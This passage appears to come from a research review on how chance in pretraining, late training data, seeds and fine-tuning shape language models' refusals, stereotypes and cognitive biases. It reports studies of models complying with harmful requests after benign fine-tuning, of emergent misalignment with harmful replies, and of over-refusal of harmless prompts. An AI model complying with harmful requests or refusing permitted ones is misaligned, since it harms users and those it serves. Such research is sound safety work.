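Chance in pretraining has nearly the opposite effect. For models trained on DCLM-Baseline, the recipe the researchers studied most closely, compliance rates have a variance of 0.122 across requests. The pretraining run accounts for a share of about 0.171 of this variance, so a run typically moves the rate on a single request by √(0.171 × 0.122) = 0.14, or 14 points, up for some requests and down for others. Most of these shifts cancel out in an average over 3,212 requests. If they were independent, they would move the average by only 14/√3,212 = 0.25 points, a twelfth of the 3-point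 shift. But the shifts are partly correlated, because a run can make a model slightly more or less compliant across many requests at once. This is why the base model still accounts for about a third of the variance in averages, and why one model's average is typically 3.44 points from its recipe's average.

How the variance in averages is divided also depends on the judge. When Qwen3Guard, a second moderation model, was the judge, the base model's share rose to 49% and the recipe's fell to 23%. When the researchers counted only responses on which both judges agreed, the two shares were almost equal, at 38% and 39%. The choice of judge made much less difference to the run's effect on profiles. In the 12 DCLM-Baseline models, the drop from same-base to same-recipe pairs was 0.173 with WildGuard and 0.147 with Qwen3Guard.

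For harmless requests, the pretraining run seems to matter most even for the average refusal rate. On the study's 1,774 harmless prompts, many of which superficially resemble harmful ones, the base model accounted for 72% of the variance in average rates and the recipe for 12%. The three DCLM-Baseline runs used the same data and training procedure, but models from the first run refused about 40% of the harmless prompts, those from the second 28% and those from the third 32%, according to WildGuard and averaged over four post-training seeds. A developer who measured over-refusal on the second run and released a model from the first would have underestimated it by 12 points.

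### Repeating a run from its own seed

Same-base pairs share a pretraining seed as well as a pretraining run, so their similarity might come from the seed. If it did, a developer could recreate a model's refusals by reusing its seed. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one of the DCLM-Baseline models twice more with the original seed. Both new runs had the same initial weights and data order as the original. Each took about four days on eight processors.

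In short test runs with this seed, the weights differed by a relative difference of about 0.0000025 after the first training step, which is consistent with rounding on the graphics processors. By step 100, the difference had grown to about 0.02. In the first full repeat, the weights at step 2,500 of 69,369 were 86% as far from the original's as those of a run with another seed would be. By the end of training, they were 94% as far.

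The two repeated runs were as capable as the three released runs, averaging 58.1% and 57.8% on ten benchmarks, compared with 57.9%. But their refusals differed after post-training. Models from different runs with the same seed had a mean corrected correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs of this recipe with different seeds and 0.985 for models sharing a base model. Reusing the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between different-seed runs and models sharing a base model.

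Even this small benefit is uncertain, because the evidence comes from a few base models. On harmless prompts, the repeated runs were less alike than runs with different seeds (0.819 compared with 0.851). There is no obvious reason why sharing a seed would make models less similar, so differences of this size may well be due to chance.

The researchers also separated the effects of the starting weights and the data order, both of which the pretraining seed controls. They pretrained one model with the starting weights of the first DCLM-Baseline run and the data order of the second, and another with the reverse combination. Pairs that shared only starting weights correlated at 0.822, as did pairs that shared only data order, and pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823, so neither factor made a detectable difference. The 95% intervals for these differences run from about −0.008 to 0.006,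 but they account only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Leaving out one base model at a time gave standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Unlike repeating pretraining, repeating post-training had no measurable effect on refusal profiles. The researchers post-trained 12 models a second time from the same base models with the same seeds, changing only how the work was split between processors. The corrected correlation between the original and repeated models averaged 0.9999. Rounding differences also occur in post-training, but they likely matter less partly because post-training is short and starts from a trained model, whereas pretraining starts from random weights and gives small differences much longer to grow. The result also supports the noise correction, since two models that behave alike should have a corrected correlation close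 to 1.

A developer therefore cannot recreate a model's refusals from a record of the data, code and seed alone. Software settings that force processors to add numbers in a fixed order might make pretraining repeatable, but the study did not test them. Without those settings, the only way to preserve the refusals is to keep a copy of the base model's weights.

### Checks and limits

Chang and colleagues repeated the main comparison with smaller models trained on DCLM-Baseline.

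| Model size | Same-base pairs | Same-recipe pairs | Difference | Mean compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.204 | 78% |
| 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.211 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.171 | 49% |

The pretraining run had a large effect at all three sizes, but the results show no reliable trend for predicting whether still larger models would depend less on chance. The difference in refusals was smaller at 1 billion parameters. When WildGuard labelled whether responses were harmful instead, the difference was larger at that size, at 0.165 compared with 0.064 at 150 million parameters. The smallest models complied with most requests, which left less room for their profiles to differ.

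In a second check, the researchers replaced the safety examples in Tülu 3 with the same number from other public datasets. The difference between same-base and same-recipe pairs was 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the original safety data. The effect is therefore not specific to one set of safety examples, although they tested only one recipe and left the preference optimization unchanged.

A more serious concern is that the judge, WildGuard, often labelled refusals as compliance. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of responses from the 150 models by hand, without seeing the judge's labels. They classed 30% of the responses as compliance, while WildGuard classed 55%. Nearly half of WildGuard's compliance labels were wrong, but it missed only about 2% of the responses that did comply. Correcting for these errors lowers the average compliance rate of the 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8%.

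If the judge makes the same errors on both models of a same-base pair, it also exaggerates their similarity. To test this, the two researchers labelled 1,200 responses, three from each of four models to each of 100 requests. Their labels gave correlations of 0.635 for same-base pairs and 0.479 for same-recipe pairs, a difference of 0.156 (interval 0.036 to 0.294). WildGuard's labels for the same responses gave a difference of 0.203. These correlations are low because they come from only three responses per request and the researchers did not correct them for noise.

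The human labels therefore confirm that the effect exists, but its size is uncertain because the judge may have added anywhere from nothing to 0.157 to the difference. The researchers who applied the labels were not neutral either, since one of them had registered the study's predictions, and that researcher's view prevailed in 214 of the 332 disagreements. Even so, each researcher's labels showed a difference on their own, of 0.144 and 0.124.

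The largest limitation is that no model had more than 1 billion parameters. Companies deploy much larger models, and repeating their pretraining would be very expensive. Each of the ten 7-billion-parameter runs by Madaan and colleagues took about 15,000 processor-hours, according to Chang and colleagues, and those models never learned to refuse. The finding could weaken at larger sizes if better models generalize from safety examples in more similar ways, or it could persist because pretraining at any size starts from random weights.

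The results also come from a single training procedure, with fairly weak safety training. According to WildGuard, the DCLM-Baseline models complied with 22% to 30% of harmful requests even when the wording was plain. Same-recipe pairs were more closely correlated on those requests (0.89) than on adversarially worded ones (0.81). With stronger safety training, both runs might refuse nearly every harmful request. The correlation could then be low because the rates hardly vary, even though the two models almost always behave the same way.

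One comparison suggests that the length of pretraining may also matter. Ai2's released OLMo 2 1B went through nearly the same two post-training stages, but it was pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as the DataDecide models. Its refusal profile had an average correlation of 0.636 with those of the 150 models, well below the average for cross-recipe pairs. OLMo 2 also differs in architecture and data mixture, so it is unclear which difference was responsible.

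### Stereotypes across ten runs

Stereotype tests can be too small to show whether runs differ. Yahia and colleagues tested the ten PolyPythias runs with 410 million parameters. The standard deviation of their overall scores was 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. Scores on physical appearance ranged from 45.83% to 65.28%, which the researchers cite as evidence of substantial variation between seeds.

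That category has only 72 of the benchmark's 1,677 items, so the highest and lowest scores differ by 14 items. The test compares fixed probabilities rather than randomly sampled responses, so repeating it with the same model and items would give practically the same score. The range might be different with 72 other sentence pairs about appearance.

Chance could explain almost all of the variation between the ten runs on the physical-appearance items. The runs chose the stereotyped version in 57% of these 72 items on average. If each choice were an independent draw with this probability, the standard deviation between runs would be √(0.57 × 0.43/72) = 0.058, or 5.8 points, and the highest and lowest of ten scores would typically be about 18 points apart. The observed standard deviation was 5.9 points, and the observed range was 19.4 points.

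The same calculation for the other categories gives a more complicated picture. The table leaves out a residual category with 11 items.

| CrowS-Pairs category | Items | Standard deviation across runs | Expected if choices were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 65 | 3.91 | 5.55 |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 5.91 | 5.83 |
| Age | 91 | 3.85 | 5.20 |
| Sexual orientation | 93 | 2.17 | 5.09 |
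| Religion | 111 | 1.74 | 4.61 |
| Socioeconomic status | 190 | 1.53 | 3.53 |
| Nationality | 216 | 2.48 | 3.38 |
| Gender | 320 | 1.31 | 2.75 |
| Race or colour | 508 | 2.25 | 2.22 |
| All items | 1,677 | 1.21 | 1.22 |

In most categories, the runs varied less than independent choices would, as expected, since all of them saw the same corpus and so agree on many items. If physical appearance followed this pattern, its standard deviation would be about 2 to 4 points. The actual value is 5.9, which may include some real difference between runs. However, physical appearance is the most variable of the larger categories, and a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter. The 19-point range is therefore weak evidence that pretraining runs differ in how they treat physical appearance in general. Van der Wal and colleagues similarly attributed the large variance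 in their gender-bias tests of these models to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences in bias.

Two unstable runs, seeds 3 and 4, account for much of the variation in the overall score. They were the outliers in accuracy and also had the lowest CrowS-Pairs scores, at 50.1% and 48.8%. Without them, the standard deviation falls from 1.21 to 0.73 points. Seed 3's score is the closest of the ten to the nominally unbiased 50%, but this may only be because the run was worse at modelling language. Yahia and colleagues found that the seed closest to 50% differed between the two benchmarks and that the ranking of seeds changed during training, so choosing the least biased seed would not be a dependable way to reduce stereotypes.

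Variation between runs also makes it harder to judge how data affects stereotypes. The researchers tested one DataDecide model for each of the 25 recipes and found a standard deviation of 1.77 points on CrowS-Pairs. If DataDecide runs vary as much as the ten Pythia runs, chance in pretraining would account for about half of the variance between these models (1.21²/1.77² = 0.47). The estimate is rough because the suites differ in size and architecture. On stereotypes about physical appearance, the 25 recipes varied less than the ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.93 points.

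The study's claims about particular recipes are therefore uncertain. For example, keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Each run's score has a standard deviation of 1.21 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The decrease could easily be due to chance, and the increase is only moderately strong evidence of an effect.

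A stereotype test might give more consistent results if it recorded how much more probable one sentence is than the other, instead of only which is more probable. Near-ties that flip between runs would then have less effect on the score. When Madaan and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring on COPA with the probability that a model assigned to its answer, the ratio of the average score to the standard deviation between runs rose from 39 to 662. Even with this change, 72 items would remain a small sample of stereotypes about appearance.

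### When stereotypes appear in training

Stereotypes appear early in pretraining, at about the same time as basic language ability. In an early run of OLMo 2 1B with closely spaced checkpoints, Yahia and colleagues found that the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 44% at step 1,000 to 56% at step 10,000, about 0.5% of the way through pretraining. Across the main run's pretraining checkpoints, the score correlated at 0.90 with a measure of how well the model predicts the last word of a passage.

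The researchers suggest that models pick up stereotypes while learning which words tend to occur together. They tested this by counting how often pairs such as "Italy" and "lazy" appeared within 40 words of each other in samples of the pretraining text. At the start of training, these counts were unrelated to which sentences the model chose. From step 2,000 onwards, the model tended to favour sentences whose word pairs occurred together more often. Runs on the same corpus learn from the same word patterns, which may be why their overall scores are so similar.

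Post-training changed these tendencies only slightly. The researchers measured the average difference in log-probability between stereotyped and opposite sentences in base and post-trained models from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. For stereotypes about professions, post-training increased the difference by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and reduced it by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

They also disrupted each model's processing of the word for the social group and then restored internal values at one point in the network. The base model's values restored the post-trained model's original tendency about as well as the post-trained model's own values did, and vice versa. Post-training seems to leave the internal basis of the stereotypes largely intact, so any chance differences that arise between base models during pretraining are likely to persist in the finished assistants.

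## Late pretraining data and repeated post-training

Two base models can also differ because the developer changed the data at the end of pretraining, for example by revising the midtraining mixture from one model in a family to the next. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested how such a change affects refusals when post-training stays the same. The models behaved almost alike after supervised fine-tuning and diverged only in the next stage.

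### Six endings to one pretraining run

Lu and colleagues took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining and continued training it in six separate branches, each with 500 million more tokens from a single source. The sources were educational web pages, web pages chosen by another quality filter (DCLM), mathematical web pages, synthetic teaching material, writing about norms and the governance of AI models, and safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

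All six branches then went through the same post-training with three seeds each. Supervised fine-tuning used 100,000 example conversations, some of which taught the model to refuse. Preference optimization used 60,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset that favours helpful answers and does not target safety.

After fine-tuning, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%, averaged over three benchmarks. Preference optimization made both refuse less. Lu and colleagues call this loss *refusal erosion*:

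erosion = refusal rate before the stage − refusal rate after it

Measuring the loss rather than the final rate prevents a branch from looking more robust merely because it refused more to begin with.

| Benchmark | Erosion, web branch | Erosion, safety branch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points | 3.3 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, harmful prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
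| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The safety branch started about 1 point below the web branch and finished about 7 points above it (64% versus 57%). Variation between post-training seeds is too small to explain this, since the standard deviation of average erosion across seeds was 0.8 points in the web branch and 0.1 in the safety branch. The BeaverTails figures exclude 196 of the 1,000 prompts because they also appeared in the sources of the safety text.

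The six branches differed slightly after fine-tuning. A joint test gave an F-statistic of 3.3, slightly above the 3.1 needed for significance at the 5% level. No single branch differed significantly from the safety branch, but a test with three seeds per branch can easily miss a small difference. After preference optimization, the F-statistic was 16.4. A developer who compared the models only after fine-tuning would have had little reason to prefer one to another and no warning of how much they would differ after preference optimization.

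### Which text, and when

Most of the other sources gave little or no protection. The DCLM and mathematics branches did no better than the web branch, and the branch trained on writing about norms had no consistent advantage. The synthetic teaching material helped on XSTest but only weakly on AdvBench. A model that skipped the extra 500 million tokens lost 37.8 points, so even ordinary web text may have helped slightly.

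The order of the training text also affected erosion. Lu and colleagues trained two more models on both the DCLM and the safety text, in opposite orders. Averaged over the three benchmarks, erosion was 20.9 points when the safety text came second and 35.9 points when it came first. Both models had seen the same documents, so a list of training sources would not distinguish them.

It is unclear how the safety text protects refusals. The writing about norms contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, which suggests that the protection does not come simply from learning those phrases. A smaller change during preference optimization doesn't seem to explain it either. In a check with one seed, the weights of the web and safety branches moved by almost exactly the same relative amount.

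The safety branch also kept more of its refusals of harmless requests. Its refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless and borderline requests, fell 13.5 points less than the web branch's. The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse, rather than a better ability to recognize harmful requests. WildGuard's ratings of how harmful the responses were differed only weakly, if at all, between the branches.

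There is no good evidence that the late data affected values more broadly. Lu and colleagues asked the branches about personality and values and tested them for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses). Which branches ranked as more sycophantic depended on the scoring method, and the answers to the other questions showed no consistent pattern.

### How much late data it takes

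The protection weakened as the final 500 million tokens became a smaller share of training. At the 49-billion-token checkpoint, they amounted to about 1% of earlier pretraining and reduced erosion by 9.1 points on the full set of prompts. At 504 billion tokens (0.1%), the reduction was 3.0 points, and at 4 trillion (0.01%), it was 0.5. The standard deviation across seeds at 504 billion was 4.5 points, so the true effect there could be zero.

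A longer-trained model might also be less affected by the final data for reasons unrelated to that data's share of training. To check this, Lu and colleagues went back to the 49-billion-token checkpoint and shortened the final window. The safety text still had a clear effect at 50 million tokens (0.1%) but almost none at 5 million (0.01%), so share matters even when the checkpoint stays the same.

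These shares are small compared with current practice. Olmo 3's midtraining phase uses 100 billion tokens, at least 1.7% as many as the main phase before it. If only the share mattered, that would be enough for the choice of late data to affect refusals. But Olmo 3's midtraining mixes several kinds of text, and its main phase is more than 100 times as long as the pretraining in this experiment, so the result may not apply to Olmo 3.

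The three seeds varied post-training and evaluation but not the final 500 million tokens of pretraining, so part of the difference between any two branches could come from chance in those last steps. Chance probably does not explain the whole effect, because putting safety text last also reduced erosion in the order experiment and in a repeat with Pythia 1B. In that repeat, the web branch lost 25.3 points and the safety branch lost 10.5, although the safety branch had started about 5 points lower.

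### Refusals lost during reinforcement learning

The two branches also diverged under reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues used GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from those that score above the group's average. The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, and a program checked the answers. Both branches improved from almost no correct answers to about 59% correct, but the web branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety branch's by 6.1. Training on a second arithmetic task lowered the rates by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively.

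This experiment also repeated reinforcement learning, with three seeds per branch. The standard deviation of erosion across seeds was about 3 points on the first task and 2 on the second, higher than under preference optimization. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but more variation is plausible because each reinforcement learning run trained on its own sampled answers, while every preference optimization run used the same 60,000 pairs.

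The refusals in this experiment were a side effect of learning arithmetic. Companies may reward refusals directly during reinforcement learning, in which case refusals could vary less between runs because all the runs are rewarded for the same behaviour. They could also vary more, for example if the reward model is unreliable on borderline requests and each run exploits its errors differently.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data with five seeds

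Many organisations fine-tune a finished assistant for their own purposes, which adds one more random stage. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated this stage with five random seeds in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two datasets of general instructions and answers, after removing the safety-related questions. Each run made five passes (epochs) over about 14,600 examples. They used LoRA, a method that needs less computation because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

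They then tested each model on the 440 harmful requests of SORRY-Bench. Every model complied much more often after fine-tuning, whichever dataset was used, although nothing in the data was harmful. The size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly complied with 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another.

Sampling noise could account for much of this 9-point gap. With a compliance rate near 78% and one response to each of 440 prompts, the standard error is at most 2 points, so five tests of an unchanged model would typically span about 4.6 points. But this gap was the largest of 20 (two models, two datasets and five epochs), and with sampling noise alone, the largest of 20 such ranges would typically be about 8 points.

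But the calculation overstates the noise because it assumes the model is equally likely to comply with every prompt. A real model nearly always complies with some prompts and nearly always refuses others, so its average varies less. If these differences account for half of the variance, the widest range from noise alone falls to under 6 points. The seed therefore probably has a real effect, but the 9-point gap is larger than its usual effect.

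Even a moderate seed effect can mislead someone who trains only one model. On average across five seeds, the fine-tuned Llama models complied more often at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero. But the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped enough that a researcher using one seed could have found the opposite.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, by contrast, complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning through the company's own service, though results again varied considerably between seeds. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during fine-tuning or when the model is in use. The same fine-tuning may therefore affect a company's hosted model differently from a model with open weights.

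### Over-refusal with two seeds

Seeds may affect refusals of harmless requests more than refusals of harmful ones. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political propaganda while still answering factual questions about politics. They repeated three of their training recipes with a second seed and compared the two versions after each of 12 epochs. Over-refusal varied most between seeds, by up to 8.0 points on XSTest's harmless prompts.

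The test sets differ greatly in size, though, and results from small sets are noisier. The table compares the largest gap on each measure with the maximum standard error from sampling for a difference between two models, assuming one response per prompt.

| Measure | Prompts | Largest gap between seeds | Highest standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 250 | 8.0 points | 4.5 points | 1.8 |
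| Over-refusal, harmless political prompts | 1,539 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Refusal of propaganda requests, main set | 6,000 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Refusal of propaganda requests, paired set | 1,539 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Unsafe responses, three benchmarks | 2,915 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Each gap is the largest of 35 comparisons, and noise alone would typically make the largest gap about 2.3 standard errors. By this standard, the clearest evidence of a seed effect comes from the main set of propaganda requests, although the gap there is only 4.1 points. The 6.5-point gap on harmless political prompts also looks real, but the 8-point gap on XSTest may be mostly noise. Over-refusal may still be less stable than refusal of harmful requests, since the gap was 6.5 points on the harmless prompts and 3.1 points on the equally large set of harmful prompts paired with them.

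López-Ávila and colleagues present the comparison as a check on sensitivity, because two seeds are too few to estimate variance. The choice of training data had a far larger effect. Training only on refusals of political requests raised over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 74%. In another comparison, adding about 5,000 harmless political prompts reduced over-refusal on such prompts from 33% to 4%.

### Cognitive biases and swapped instruction data

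Post-training directly targets refusals, but testing behaviour that nobody trained for can show how much of a model's character comes from its base. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran such a test on cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. One example is the framing effect, where a person prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

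The researchers measured 32 biases, 30 of them with 1,000 test cases each. Each test compares answers to a neutral question with answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. In the anchoring test, for example, the second version mentions an irrelevant number before asking for an estimate. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic difference and a positive score means the model shows the typical human bias.

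Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B, on each of two instruction datasets. Tülu 2, a collection of conversations, is the usual dataset for OLMo, and Flan, a collection of language tasks, is the usual one for T5. Training each combination with three seeds gave 12 models. Models should resemble each other when they share a dataset if biases come from the instruction data, or when they share a base model if biases come from pretraining.

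The seed alone made a large difference to some biases. The table gives scores for OLMo fine-tuned on Tülu 2.

| Test | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Negativity bias | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
| Status quo bias | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| Hindsight bias | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Stereotyping | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| MMLU accuracy (general knowledge) | 45% | 46% | 45% |

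Itzhak and colleagues estimate that a score within about 0.09 of zero could be due to chance in the test cases, so the changes in negativity and status quo bias are far too large to be noise. They describe the variation between seeds as moderate overall. The standard deviation for these three models averaged 0.10 over the 32 biases, but was 0.03 or less for ten biases and above 0.4 for two. Depending on the seed, a researcher could conclude that OLMo avoids the status quo or that it prefers it.

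Averaging over seeds recovered part of a stable pattern. The average scores correlated with those of the original assistants at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. About a third of the biases did not match the original even by a lenient criterion. Some of the mismatch may come from the training method, since Itzhak and colleagues, unlike the original developers, used LoRA and only a sample of the Flan data.

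Swapping the datasets suggested that pretraining was the stronger influence. The clearest example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by its logic. On logically valid arguments, all six OLMo models had negative scores, from −0.06 to −0.31, and all six T5 models had positive ones, from 0.06 to 0.11, regardless of dataset or seed.

To compare all the biases at once, the researchers listed each model's scores, much like a refusal profile, and grouped the lists either by base model or by instruction data. They rated each grouping by its silhouette score, which is near 1 if members are much closer to their own group than to the other and near 0 if the groups overlap. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. When an algorithm sorted the models into two groups using scores for individual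 scenarios, without information about the models' origin, its groups matched the division by base model with two exceptions.

However, all of these silhouette scores are low. Models in different base groups were on average only about 12% farther apart than models in the same group. So base models explain more of the pattern than instruction data does, but the two together leave much of the variation unexplained.

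Itzhak and colleagues also tested six assistants that other developers had built by fully fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Grouping them by base model again scored higher (0.096) than grouping them by instruction data (0.014). This counts against the objection that LoRA favours the base model because it leaves the original weights in place. But six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with pretraining could arise by chance one time in ten.

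The study also cannot show which part of pretraining matters. OLMo and T5 differ in size, training text and architecture (T5 has a separate component for processing the input). The variance model combines these differences, and any differences between pretraining runs, into a single effect of the base model. Two OLMo models pretrained separately on the same data could have similar biases or quite different ones.

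Cognitive biases are only a proxy for values. A model that is easily swayed by an irrelevant number may make the same judgments about lying or taxation as one that is not. A few of the tests, such as those for stereotyping and in-group favouritism, come closer to measuring moral judgment, but the effect of seeds differed between them. Stereotyping barely changed with the seed in the OLMo models above, while the in-group score of T5 fine-tuned on Flan was −0.04 and −0.08 with two seeds and 0.67 with the third.

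### Variation in emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. For example, a model that learns to give risky financial advice may then give harmful replies to someone who says they are bored. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined whether some training runs do not produce this effect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B repeatedly on risky financial advice, varying the learning rate schedule rather than the random seed.

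Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which the run that had learned the bad financial advice better (it had a lower training loss) also behaved better on other questions. With 24 test questions, the largest gaps within such pairs were 10 to 19 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 to 320 questions, the largest gaps shrank to between 1.5 and 4 points. They concluded that no schedule had found a meaningfully safer solution. Training loss was a better guide to a run's safety, and it correlated with safety scores at 0.75 to 0.84 on the 320-question set.

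The large gaps on 24 questions are unlikely to be noise from random answers. Each model answered every question at least 50 times, so an average over 24 questions includes at least 1,200 answers and has a standard error of at most 1.4 points. More likely, the runs really differed on particular questions, and these differences cancelled out over a longer test. Refusals vary between pretraining runs in the same way, with large changes on single requests and small changes in the average.

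When fine-tuning causes broad misbehaviour, the questions on which it appears also depend partly on the starting model. Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activity on each question, measured before any training on bad advice or code, to predict between 22% and 52% of the variation in later scores across questions. Activity from the original base model predicted the scores about as well as activity from the safety-trained assistant.

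Some apparent differences between runs come from overlooked features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on risky and safe financial advice. The model recovered after about 40 safe examples and then seemed immune to further risky ones. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the immunity disappeared once the researchers made the lengths similar. Anyone comparing two versions of a model should rule out such causes before attributing a difference to chance.

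### Why seed effects differ between studies

The measured effect of the post-training seed ranges from almost nothing to a reversal of the result. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.984 between the refusal profiles of models that differed only in this seed. Compliance varied by up to 9 points in Fraser and colleagues' experiment, and some cognitive biases changed sign. These results can all be correct because the studies measured different things under different conditions.

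A correlation between profiles ignores differences in their overall level, so changing the seed can noticeably change a model's average compliance while the correlation stays high. Cognitive biases are different because the instruction data aren't designed to teach a model how to treat the status quo, for example, so each run may develop its own tendency.

The amount of safety data probably matters too. Every model in Chang and colleagues' study was trained on the same large set of safety examples, which pulled all the runs towards similar refusals. Fraser and colleagues' data had no such examples, so nothing in training corrected a model that drifted away from refusing. When Fraser and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, compliance rose far less. Training on answers other than the model's own seems to weaken refusals, and the seed can influence by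 how much.

However, a lack of safety data does not always make the outcome unpredictable. The preference optimization in Lu and colleagues' experiment did not target safety and lowered the web branch's refusal rate by 32 points, yet results across seeds were within about a point of each other. Lu and colleagues used over three times as many test prompts as Fraser and colleagues and set the temperature to zero, which removes most sampling noise. Some of the difference between the two studies' results may therefore come from how they measured refusals.

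The same models can also show large or small seed effects depending on the choice of prompts. Suppose that a model refuses a request with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is its overall leaning towards refusal, and that a new seed raises z by 0.4. The refusal rate for a borderline request rises from 50% to 60%, while the rate for a request already refused 99% of the time rises only to 99.3%. A test made up of blatantly harmful requests would therefore show almost no change.

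The results for OLMo 2 1B after 4 trillion tokens are consistent with this. After preference optimization, the web branch refused 99.7% of AdvBench requests, with no measurable variation between seeds. It refused 85% of XSTest's harmful prompts, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, although XSTest also has fewer prompts, which adds noise.

Borderline requests are better for comparing seeds, even though responses to them vary more from one attempt to the next. A small change in z shifts the refusal rate p in proportion to p(1 − p), while the sampling error grows only with the square root of p(1 − p). Detecting the same small change in z would take about 25 times as many responses to a request refused 99% of the time as to one refused 50% of the time.

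## Refusals across model sizes

In some model families, every size refuses at nearly the same rate, but in others the rate varies. This matters because customers usually choose a model by size, and a developer that has tested its largest model may want to say that the smaller ones are equally safe. In most published comparisons, the models differ in training as well as in size.

### The case for consistent families

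*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) makes the broadest case that families are consistent. It tested 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on four benchmarks at temperature zero. OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless prompts that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, and XSTest has 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. ToxiGen has about 250,000 statements about social groups, half of them hateful, and BOLD has 7,201 harmless text openings from Wikipedia. Llama 3.3 70B labelled each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. Harmful compliance in this study means an unsafe answer to a harmful prompt.

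Al Hasan and Biswas concluded that refusals vary less within model families than between them. On ToxiGen, Meta's Llama models refused many harmless prompts and almost never gave unsafe answers, while Alibaba's Qwen models refused few harmless prompts. The researchers attribute such differences to each developer's post-training rather than to architecture or size, and conclude that one model is a reasonable guide to others with the same post-training lineage.

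Their statistical support is weak. An F-test comparing the difference between family averages with the spread inside each family gave F = 5.73 (p = 0.07) for over-refusal and F = 3.42 (p = 0.14) for harmful compliance. Neither result is significant at the 5% level. The ToxiGen scores of three Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three Qwen models with 7 billion give exactly the same F value for over-refusal. The test therefore compares generations of similar size and can't show whether size matters. Within the Llama family, over-refusal was 6.6% for Llama 2 7B, 17.1% for Llama 3 8B and 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, while the three Qwen models ranged only from 2.7% to 3.3%.

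The study's full results do include three families with more than one size. The table shows their scores on OR-Bench.

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B (distilled) | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B (distilled) | 0.13% | 15.69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
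| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.32% | 0.00% |

The Qwen2.5 results support the claim of consistency, but those for the other two families do not. The larger Llama model complied with harmful prompts more than nine times as often as the smaller one, while the larger DeepSeek model complied about half as often as the smaller one. Both differences are well outside the 95% intervals. Llama 3.3 70B was much closer to the Qwen models in over-refusal than to Llama 3.1 8B.

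The Llama comparison has two weaknesses. The models differ in version as well as size, and the 70B model judged its own answers. A second judge, Qwen2.5 32B, agreed closely with the first on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but not on harmful compliance (0.36). The over-refusal results are therefore more reliable than the harmful-compliance results. In all three families, the smallest model refused harmless prompts most often.

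### Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5

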